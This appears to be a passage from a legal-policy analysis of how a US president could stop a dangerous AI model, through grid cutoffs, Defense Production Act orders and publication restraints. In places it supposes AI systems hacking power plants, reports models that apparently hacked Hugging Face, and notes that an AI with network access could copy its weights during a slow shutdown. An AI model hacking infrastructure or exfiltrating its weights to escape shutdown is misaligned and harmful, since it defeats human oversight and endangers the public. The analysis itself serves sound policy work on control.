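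The backup orders are the closest the federal government has come to telling data centers to get off the grid. But the data centers switched to backup power, and their computers kept running. If the department issued the same order to a company with a dangerous model, the company could comply by switching to diesel generators and continue its training run.

### Grid security emergencies

Congress added a stronger power, section 215A, to the Federal Power Act in 2015. It applies to a "grid security emergency", which *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1* defines as a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm, or a direct physical attack. The event must be happening or about to happen, and it must seriously affect the reliability of the grid's critical equipment.

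The president has to identify the emergency in a written directive and promptly notify Congress. The energy secretary can then order, without a hearing, whatever "emergency measures" the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the president must issue a new directive each time the secretary renews it.

This power is better suited to a shutdown than section 202(c) because "emergency measures" is much broader than generation or delivery. The secretary can also give orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical grid equipment. A large data center that takes electricity directly from the transmission system is arguably a user.

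Suppose an AI system running in a Virginia data center broke into the control systems of several power plants and began switching them off. The president could issue a directive, and the secretary could order the utility to disconnect the data center or order the data center's owner to shut it down. The owner might object that an AI system cannot commit a "malicious" act if no person intended the attack, as apparently no one did when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. A court would probably be reluctant to accept that argument during the outages, but the statute does not settle the question.

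If the same system were designing a pathogen or breaking into banks, section 215A would not apply, because the grid would be in no danger.

### Disconnecting one customer because of what it computes

Neither section clearly lets the Energy Department disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing. The department could argue that its power under section 202(c) to require delivery of electricity includes the power to decide who receives it, but that argument would be very weak. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and a power to require the delivery of electricity is even less likely to include a power to cut it off.

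Grid operators already have plans for disconnecting customers when supply runs short, so a secretary could also wait for a real shortage and put the dangerous data center first on the list. But the company would call the shortage a pretext, and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason was contrived. The reason for the cutoff would also disappear once the weather changed and the shortage ended.

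The company might win the argument only after the order had ended. The Federal Power Act requires a party to ask the department to reconsider before going to court, and the department has 30 days to respond. A three-day order would expire long before that deadline, although the company could ask a court for emergency relief in the meantime.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has been cautious about cutting power to data centers. In October 2026, it considered a plan by the grid operator PJM to curtail large customers that had not arranged for matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). In November, PJM and other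 grid operators filed new proposals, some of which dealt with making large customers more flexible (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A company fighting a federal cutoff would certainly cite the commission's view of state jurisdiction, although the commission was not ruling on emergency powers.

### State curtailment laws and on-site power

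Texas has gone furthest toward building the physical means of a cutoff. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator is cutting off customers to prevent a wider blackout. In a grid emergency, the operator can also tell large sites to use less electricity or switch to their backup generators.

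Like the federal orders, the Texas law depends on a shortage of electricity, so it gives officials no authority over a data center that is running a dangerous model when supply is adequate. The law would still help a president who had lawful authority from another source, because the switch for disconnecting the data center would already be installed. The president could not order Texas officials to use it, since the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot command state officers to carry out a federal program. The president could ask the utility to act voluntarily, but a utility that disconnected a paying customer without legal authority would risk a lawsuit.

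A growing number of AI companies also generate electricity on site, often with gas turbines, to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. If a data center produces all of its own power, the local utility can't cut it off. The government would have to order the owner to shut down the turbines or else cut off the gas supply, but sections 202(c) and 215A give it no general power over gas pipelines.

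### A cutoff at a one-gigawatt training site

A hypothetical training site draws 1,000 megawatts from the grid, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run 500,000 chips. It also has 100 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each and enough fuel to run them all for 48 hours, roughly a million gallons.

When the utility cuts the power, batteries keep the most important machines running until the generators start. The generators supply 300 megawatts, enough for 150,000 chips. The training run stops, and the company loses the work done since the last checkpoint, perhaps an hour's worth. It could restart the run at a smaller scale, but the generators would burn about 21,000 gallons of diesel an hour. After two days, the site would need two or three tanker trucks of diesel every hour. If the government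 could keep the site off the grid and turn back the trucks, it would stop the restarted run.

Running a finished model takes far less power. Suppose one copy fits on a rack of 72 chips, which would need 144 kilowatts. A single generator could power 20 of these racks. If the company switched off everything else, the fuel on site could in principle run one rack for more than 11 years. A power cut could therefore end a large training run within days but still leave a determined company able to run a copy of the model.

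Grid operators would also want some warning. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once. Demand fell by 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to reduce power plant output to keep the grid stable. A gradual shutdown over an hour would be safer for the grid, but it would give the company, or an AI system with network access, time to copy the weights elsewhere. One terabyte of weights takes about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. The president would therefore want to shut off the network cables before the power, but section 706 does not allow that in peacetime.

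## The Defense Production Act, from 1950 to its December 2026 expiry date

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, so that the military could get what it needed from companies ahead of their other customers. It looks more promising for an AI crisis than the laws on cables and electricity, because a president can use it in peacetime, without declaring an emergency, to give orders about the computers themselves. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their models, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to override one developer's restrictions. But Congress wrote the act to make companies produce things, whereas a president facing a dangerous model would want a company to stop. Most of the act will also expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

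### What is left of the 1950 act

U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) originally had seven titles, four of which Congress has since repealed. Title II let the president requisition property and, from 1951, condemn it (take it through a court). Titles IV, V and VI covered wages and prices, labor disputes, and credit. All of these powers had ended by July 1953. Under Title II, a president might have taken over a data center and paid the owner. Today a president would need another law to do that. Without one, the seizure would fail for the same reason as Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

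Title I contains the act's two main powers over companies, both in section 101.

Under the priority power, the president can require a company to accept an order and fill it before any other customer's, if the president considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Defense Department gives priority ratings to roughly 300,000 orders a year. The power does not cover employment contracts, so a president could not use it to make an AI company's engineers stay and help the government find copies of a model.

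Under the allocation power, the president can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions seem necessary for the national defense. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. The act's definition of facilities covers most buildings and the services that go with them, so it should cover a data center and the computing it provides.

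Congress limited both powers in 1953, as the war was ending. Since then, a president has had to make an extra finding before using them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, according to the text and notes in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. An order to a single company would probably not need this finding, because the statute requires it only for controls on general civilian distribution. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition for any use of Title I.

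A president can make the finding quickly. In March 2020, five days after declaring the coronavirus pandemic a national emergency, President Trump made it in one sentence of an executive order, covering all the health and medical resources needed against the virus. The following month, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks, respirators and surgical gloves without its approval. This is the best modern precedent for using the DPA to forbid something. But FEMA restricted the exports because hospitals were running out of masks and it wanted to keep them for American patients, not because it objected to the masks themselves.

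### Subsidies, surveys and permission to cooperate

Title III lets the government help companies produce more by making or guaranteeing loans, buying goods, or promising to buy them later. In a crisis, a president might use these powers to expand the supply of tools for defending computer networks. Paying a company to leave its chips idle would be hard to describe as expanding or protecting production.

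Under section 705 of Title VII, the president can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, by subpoena if necessary. Any such inquiry must serve the administration of the act, which Congress specified includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the inquiry's purpose and check that no other agency already has adequate data.

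Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under government-approved agreements in ways that antitrust law would otherwise punish. Title VII also lets the government keep a reserve of industry executives it can call into service, which might quickly bring in people who know how to run a large computing cluster.

All of these powers depend on the act's definition of "national defense", which has grown well beyond weapons. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, some foreign assistance, and directly related activities. It also includes emergency preparedness and the "protection and restoration" of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the act for baby formula and, in April 2026, for natural gas. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned it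 into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Responding to an AI system that was attacking hospitals or helping someone make a pathogen would fit the definition more easily than supplying baby formula does. A president's lawyers would have much more trouble showing that the act authorizes the particular order they want than showing that the emergency meets the definition.

A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. As under section 706, the threat of prison would matter more to an AI company's executives than the fine.

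### The 2023 reporting duty

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI policy. One part used the DPA to require companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were developing, or intended to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models. These were broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Companies had to describe their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

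Until the department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days. Real training runs often get less than half that speed, so a month is more realistic. The cluster reports could therefore have warned officials about a large run before it started.

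The duty took effect within about three months, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It never finished the rule, and Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

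The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued shortly before the revocation that Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and history. It said that collecting test results is unrelated to the act's traditional goals of boosting production, stockpiling, or giving the government priority in acquiring tangible goods. Republicans in Congress called the duty overreach. Ball and Frazier doubted that the DPA could be a stable basis for vetting models before release.

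The history is less one-sided than the Mercatus Center suggests. In 2011 the Commerce Department used section 705 to make telecommunications companies list the foreign-made equipment and software in their networks and report suspicious hardware, because officials were worried about Chinese spying. Nobody expected that survey to increase production. A president can also cite the specific language on industry studies. But Biden's order went further than a survey, because it created a continuing duty for an industry whose main customers were civilians. A single demand for everything a company knows about one dangerous model would be easier to defend.

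Such a demand would be most useful in case 1. Officials could require the company to list every checkpoint and the machines that held it, and to explain what the model had done in testing, but section 705 would not let them order a halt.

### The Pentagon's threat of February 2026

The government's next attempt to use the DPA on an AI company was far more coercive. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted those restrictions removed by that Friday. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the DPA and use the software even if the company did not agree.

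The threat did not specify what a DPA order would require, and the order's legality depended on that. Rozenshtein analyzed the possibilities the next day.

The government could have demanded faster access to the product Anthropic already sold, which is an ordinary use of the priority power. But faster access would not have removed the restrictions.

The government was most likely to demand the same model without the contractual restrictions, and whether it could legally do so was a closer question. It could argue that it wanted an existing product on different terms, since the weights would be identical, and that the allocation power let it set those terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of what it sold, and that no customer could buy Claude without them. The Commerce Department's regulations gave Anthropic some support, because by default they let a supplier reject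 a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, although the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government.

The Pentagon would have had a weaker legal case if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing such tasks. A retrained model looks like a new product, and it is doubtful that the government can use the act to make a company create one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, had studied the act's possible uses for AI in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Baker noted that some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally supply, but he thought Congress should have stated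 such a power clearly if it meant to grant it.

Rozenshtein compared forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a court treated a developer's training decisions as expression.

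Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts considered the proposed use of the act unprecedented and expected legal challenges. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had not passed the act to help officials "extort American companies".

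No court had to decide, because when the deadline arrived, Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) noted that Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase the products out because few other AI companies could work in classified settings.

A president who wanted a company to add safeguards could borrow the Pentagon's reasoning and argue that if the allocation power lets the government remove conditions from a service, it also lets the government impose them. In case 2, the Commerce Department might order a developer to offer its hosted model only with hacking tasks disabled until it fixed the flaw in its safeguards. The developer could probably comply by filtering requests, without retraining the model. But it would have a strong argument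 against the order, because the government would not be acquiring anything or directing a scarce service to someone who needed it more.

A company that wanted to fight a DPA order would probably obey it under protest, because disobeying it can bring criminal penalties, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Those days of compliance might be the most valuable part of the order for a president trying to stop something dangerous. Even without an order, the possibility that the government will use a power is sometimes enough to bring a company to an agreement, as Baker observed.

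### Trump's September 2026 claim that existing law is enough

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. On September 12, Amodei proposed a three-step framework for pacing AI development. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it.

Trump dismissed these concerns two days later. He wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he added. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things.

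The post did not name a statute. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) interpreted it as a reference to the DPA and other national security laws, and reported experts' warnings that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models. The experts were right about the DPA, which the government had used to collect information from AI developers and to threaten one of them, but never to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Trump's remark about stopping Amodei fits the export-control order of June 2026 better than anything officials had done under the DPA.

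### Taking chips away from a training run

The most direct way to use the DPA to stop an AI developer's work would be to allocate its computing capacity to someone else. The Commerce Department's regulations support this more clearly than the act does. They provide for an "allocation directive", which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, prohibit it from using particular materials, services or facilities, or require it to divert them to another purpose.

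Suppose the model in case 1 is training on 500,000 chips that its developer rents from a cloud company. During testing, engineers discover that an early version can find serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals and water plants. Federal agencies want to search for the same flaws and repair them before anyone else builds a similar model, which requires an enormous amount of computing power. The department directs the cloud company to divert all 500,000 chips to that work for 30 days, which stops the training run.

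The cloud company would have good reason to comply. Under section 707 of the act, no one can be held liable for damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so the developer could not successfully sue the cloud company for breaking its contract.

The department would probably not need the extra finding about the civilian market, because taking one cluster would not control the general distribution of a material. It would need the finding if it took chips from every frontier developer at once, and the scarcity of advanced AI chips would make the finding believable.

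The order would be much harder to defend if the agencies had no work for the chips. The regulations allow allocation only when priority orders cannot meet the government's needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. A directive that left the chips idle would relieve no shortage. The developer would argue that the department had invented a shortage to ban a training run, and a judge might well agree, since the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason in the census case.

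An allocation also has to cover nearly all of the developer's chips to work. If the agencies needed only 300,000 of the 500,000 chips, the developer could continue the run on the other 200,000. A run with 100 days left would then take about 250 days, assuming its speed fell in proportion to the number of chips. The delay might be useful, but the developer would still be training the model, and its staff could run existing checkpoints on a few dozen of the remaining chips.

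A president might also consider section 102, which makes it illegal to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce. Trump used it in 2020 against people stockpiling medical supplies. It applies only to quantities beyond the reasonable needs of a business or household, or to goods held for resale above the market price. An AI developer using all its chips is not hoarding them in any ordinary sense.

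In case 3, the department could direct cloud companies not to let customers run a particular open-weight model. It would again have to explain what shortage this relieved, and the directive would not affect people who run the model on their own computers.

### Filling a developer's machines with government work

The government could try to tie up a developer's machines, without forbidding their use, by placing priority orders so large that the company had no capacity left for other customers or its own research. The Institute for Law & AI raised a similar possibility in 2024 but thought the government was unlikely to try it.

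The method suits case 2 better than case 1. Suppose a developer uses 200,000 chips to serve a hosted model to the public. The government could place a rated order for the chips' full capacity, which would take priority over other customers' orders and make them wait. At $3 per chip-hour, the government would pay $600,000 an hour, or about $202 million for two weeks. The federal government could afford this, but officials could spend the money only if Congress had already appropriated it for a suitable purpose.

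The result is somewhat absurd, because the government would have to run a dangerous model on 200,000 chips to keep the public away from it. The government could send the model harmless requests, such as translating old documents, but would then struggle to explain why the order was necessary for the national defense. It would have a better case if it asked for the computing capacity without the model and used that capacity for defensive work.

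Asking for raw capacity creates a different problem, because the regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the previous two years. A cloud company rents out chips every day, so it could not rely on this exception. A developer that owns its chips and sells only access to its models might be able to, especially for a cluster it uses only for training. The Commerce Department could override the exception, but the company would then have a real dispute to take to court.

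The act's wording causes further difficulty in case 1. A rated order takes priority over performance under "any other contract or order", and a company's own training run is neither a contract nor an order. The regulations do require a supplier to schedule its operations to meet the delivery date, which might leave no machines free for the run. But the company could keep training if it could fill the government's order with other machines, or it could finish the order early and restart the run.

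### A joint pause under section 708

Section 708 would work differently, because every company would have to agree. If several leading developers privately decided to stop training larger models for three months, they would risk prosecution and private lawsuits, since antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. An approved agreement under section 708 gives them a defense against those antitrust claims, and against claims for breach of contract if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency.

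The president, or an official acting for the president, must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Officials then consult the companies and draft an agreement in meetings that are normally open to the public. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreement can take effect once the government publishes that finding.

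The first step is easy. Trump made this finding about munitions shortages in June 2026, in a memo to Hegseth that The Washington Times (2026) reported. The remaining steps can take months, and an AI developer might finish a training run in that time. Trump delegated authority to set up medical supply agreements on March 27, 2020, but FEMA's agreement with manufacturers and distributors didn't take effect until August 17.

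Officials could avoid most of the delay by preparing an agreement before a crisis. The companies might decide which test results would trigger a pause, how long it would last, and how each could check that the others had stopped. The agreement would need a convincing link to the national defense, and protecting critical infrastructure from AI-driven cyberattacks would probably provide one. Past agreements have dealt with supplying goods such as ships and medical equipment, so a pause in research would be a new use. But the section's broad language fits such a pause better than Title I's language about orders and allocation fits a compulsory halt.

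The endorsements of Amodei's proposal in September suggest that some developers would be willing to discuss such an agreement. Reaching one would be harder, because a company that refused to join could keep training while its competitors waited, and the government could not use section 708 to stop it. Developers in other countries could also keep training. The protection covers only American antitrust claims, so a company with customers in Europe might still have to satisfy regulators there. However, if every major American developer joined, a voluntary pause could stop research at all of them at once, and none would have a reason to sue the government.

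### The expiry date

Congress has never made most of the DPA permanent. It has renewed or modified the act dozens of times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. A renewal passed in 2018 lasted until September 30, 2025. Congress missed that deadline, and most of the act's powers lapsed for about six weeks. A law passed that November restored them until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025, Congress extended them to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It then extended the act again, to December 11, 2026. No news of a further renewal had appeared by December 5.

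The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts four sections from expiry. Section 104 prevents the government from using the act to impose wage or price controls without Congress's approval, and restricts its use for chemical and biological weapons. Section 707 protects companies that obey orders. Section 708 covers voluntary agreements, and section 721 lets the government review foreign investments in American companies. A separate 1975 law preserves Title I's powers to increase domestic energy supplies.

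If Congress does nothing, a president facing an AI crisis on December 12 could not issue new allocation directives for chips or new priority orders for computing power under the DPA. Authority for new subsidies under Title III would end too. The power to demand information might survive, because section 705 grants it while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the termination clause does not list section 705 among its exceptions, so a company could challenge a demand.

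The president could still use section 708 to arrange a joint pause, though the legal basis for doing so would be slightly weaker. The act defines "national defense" in a section that is not among the four that survive, so lawyers would have to argue about whether the old definition still applied.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April. Its supporters also drafted the changes as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the House published the amendment's text in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In August, the Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

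The bill would let a president use Title I's priority powers only to address a national emergency that the president has declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. In a sudden AI crisis, a president could meet this condition by declaring a national emergency. The condition would be more of an obstacle to an action like the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, because officials would have to connect the order to an emergency instead of making a general claim about national defense.

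Another provision, in the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year. The president could extend this period by up to 180 days after personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. A president could still divert chips for a month to deal with an immediate danger, but would need a new law to keep advanced chips from private AI developers for more than about 18 months.

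## Secrecy orders, classification and limits on publication, from the atomic laws to AI research

Stopping a training run or withdrawing a model does little good if somebody publishes the method for building another, so a president might want to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. The government has three main ways to do that. The Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone creates it. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the patent office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. Presidents can also have information classified by executive order, but only if the government owns, produces or controls it. Most private AI research falls outside all these rules. A president could still ask a court to block publication, but the request would face First Amendment objections.

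### Nuclear information that is secret from creation

Physicists kept nuclear secrets before the government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. According to a history of classification that Mark and Scher cite, the most important of these papers was probably one with measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it.

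Congress made secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Everything in the category is secret from the start, without review by an official, until the government declassifies it. The category includes information produced outside the government, such as a bomb design that a professor works out alone. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

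The act could help a president against a dangerous AI model in one narrow situation. If the hosted model in case 2 started giving users a workable hydrogen bomb design it had pieced together from public physics, the design would fit the definition of Restricted Data, and the government could ask a judge to order the company to stop providing it. Officials might argue that the model's weights are Restricted Data too, since they can reproduce the design, but no court has considered that question.

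If the same model explained how to make a pathogen, the act would not apply, and a president cannot add new subjects to it. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could classify AI research in this way. They also expect secrecy to be harder to enforce for AI. Building a nuclear weapon requires materials that are very hard to get, but someone who learns a training method may be able to start with a personal computer.

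### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure might harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. The act also allows longer orders during a war or a declared national emergency. An applicant who willfully discloses the invention can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison. Applicants who obey can ask the government for compensation. About 6,000 orders were in effect in the early 2020s, most of them renewals.

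Patent secrecy orders can bind private inventors who have never worked for the government. In 1978, at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, the patent office imposed orders on two encryption inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government lifted them within months.

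A president could use this law against an AI company only if the company had applied for a patent on the dangerous method. Google has patented some of its AI research, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. But without applying for a patent, a company can keep a training method from its competitors as a trade secret, and a researcher can give one away by posting it online. An order would also do nothing about a rival who discovered the same method independently.

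### Classification by executive order

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying other national security information. An official with classification authority must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as scientific matters related to national security, and the government must own or control it, or have had it produced.

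The last condition excludes most of what an AI company discovers with its own money. If Anthropic's engineers find a dangerous training method, the NSA can classify its own report about the method, but the engineers' notes don't become government property. The government would have much more control if it had paid for the research or if the company had agreed to secrecy in a contract.

Contracts can also restrict what people publish. Employees with access to the most sensitive secrets must often sign agreements letting the government review their writing before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. The Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A president who persuaded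 AI researchers to sign similar agreements would have a far easier time in court than one who tried to silence researchers who had signed nothing.

### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

Classifying a document does not stop a newspaper that already has it from printing it. To stop publication, the government needs a prior restraint, an order that forbids it in advance. The government can also prosecute people after they publish, but the information is already public by then.

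In June 1971 The New York Times began publishing a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers. The government won a temporary court order that stopped the series after three days. Fifteen days later, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, six to three. In an unsigned opinion a few paragraphs long, the Court held that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption of unconstitutionality, and that the government had not overcome it.

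The usual test comes from a concurrence by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. Stewart would have blocked publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the Court's own standard, which overstates its authority. Justice Thurgood Marshall's concurrence may matter more for a president acting alone. Marshall pointed out that Congress had considered giving presidents the power to forbid such publications and had refused. He thought the courts should not supply a power that Congress had withheld, much as the justices had reasoned in the steel case.

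The government did better in 1979, when it had a statute to rely on. The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources and interviews. The magazine sent material to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that the material contained Restricted Data, and the government went to court.

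In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article. He thought it could help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industrial effort. He also reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war, which would leave nobody with free speech to protect. The Pentagon Papers were different, in his view, because they were historical and no statute had allowed the government to suppress them, while the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed an injunction. Warren concluded that the article probably violated the act and met Stewart's test.

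The magazine appealed. In September, shortly after the appeals court heard the case, a Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect, so the appeals court never ruled on Warren's decision. The magazine published the article that fall.

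*Progressive* is the government's best precedent for suppressing dangerous AI research. Warren read the word "immediate" very loosely, accepting a danger that might take years to arrive. But his ruling does not bind other courts, it depended on a statute that covers only nuclear information, and the injunction worked for just over six months. The government also had time to sue because the editors had sent it the material, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper or a set of weights online without warning anyone.

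### Encryption code as speech

In the early 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license. He sued, arguing that the rules were a prior restraint, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code (the text that programmers write) is speech.

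In May 1999, a federal appeals court also sided with Bernstein, but it limited its reasoning to source code that cryptographers use to exchange ideas. It expressed no view on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000 and the larger panel never decided the case, so the opinion, though influential, is not binding.

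Two later rulings remained in force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, even in machine-readable form. It still upheld an order forbidding a website to post the program, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

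This distinction matters for AI. Courts are very hostile to restrictions based on what speech says. If a restriction targets something else, such as a program's function, the government usually has to show only that it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher list several cases since *Bernstein* in which courts let the government restrict software on this basis, including one about files for 3D-printing guns.

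### A training method, a set of weights and a model's answers

Suppose a university researcher plans to publish a paper showing how a few hundred dollars of extra training can turn any good open-weight model into a competent guide to making a pathogen, and the president wants to stop its publication.

A research paper has the strongest claim to protection. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them. They expect it to cover research at universities, and probably at companies too, although courts might protect commercial research less. Classifying a paper on such research and forbidding its publication would be a clear prior restraint.

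The government would have to persuade a judge that this particular paper would cause a disaster, even though someone would first have to read it, retrain a model, obtain laboratory supplies and succeed at difficult biology. Mark and Scher noted that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. A government lawyer would have more evidence in December 2026, including the OpenAI models' unintended hack of Hugging Face. But that evidence concerns other systems, and the lawyer would have no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to cite. The president would probably lose unless the evidence was overwhelming, though a judge might well block publication for a few days while considering the case.

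The researcher might instead plan to release the retrained weights, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect. They compare weights to object code because weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. They say the *Bernstein* court refused to protect object code, but that court left the question open, and the *Corley* court protected object code.

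A researcher could also reply that weights are the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. If the government banned a set of weights because of what the model might tell people, a court could see the ban as a restriction on the model's answers. Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics could call a language model's function inseparable from its expression. The researcher's reply seems strong against a ban on a model with objectionable political views. It is weaker against a ban on a model that breaks into computers, because the government can point to what the model does.

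Whether a court would uphold an order blocking the release of weights may therefore depend less on whether weights count as speech than on how narrowly officials write the order. An order against one model with a tested ability to help make pathogens would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, if a statute authorized it. An order against all open-weight models above a certain size would restrict much harmless research. After the release, when the problem has become case 3, a court order against the researcher would achieve about as little as the *Progressive* injunction did after the letter appeared. If the president tried to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, that law's exemption for informational materials would be a further obstacle.

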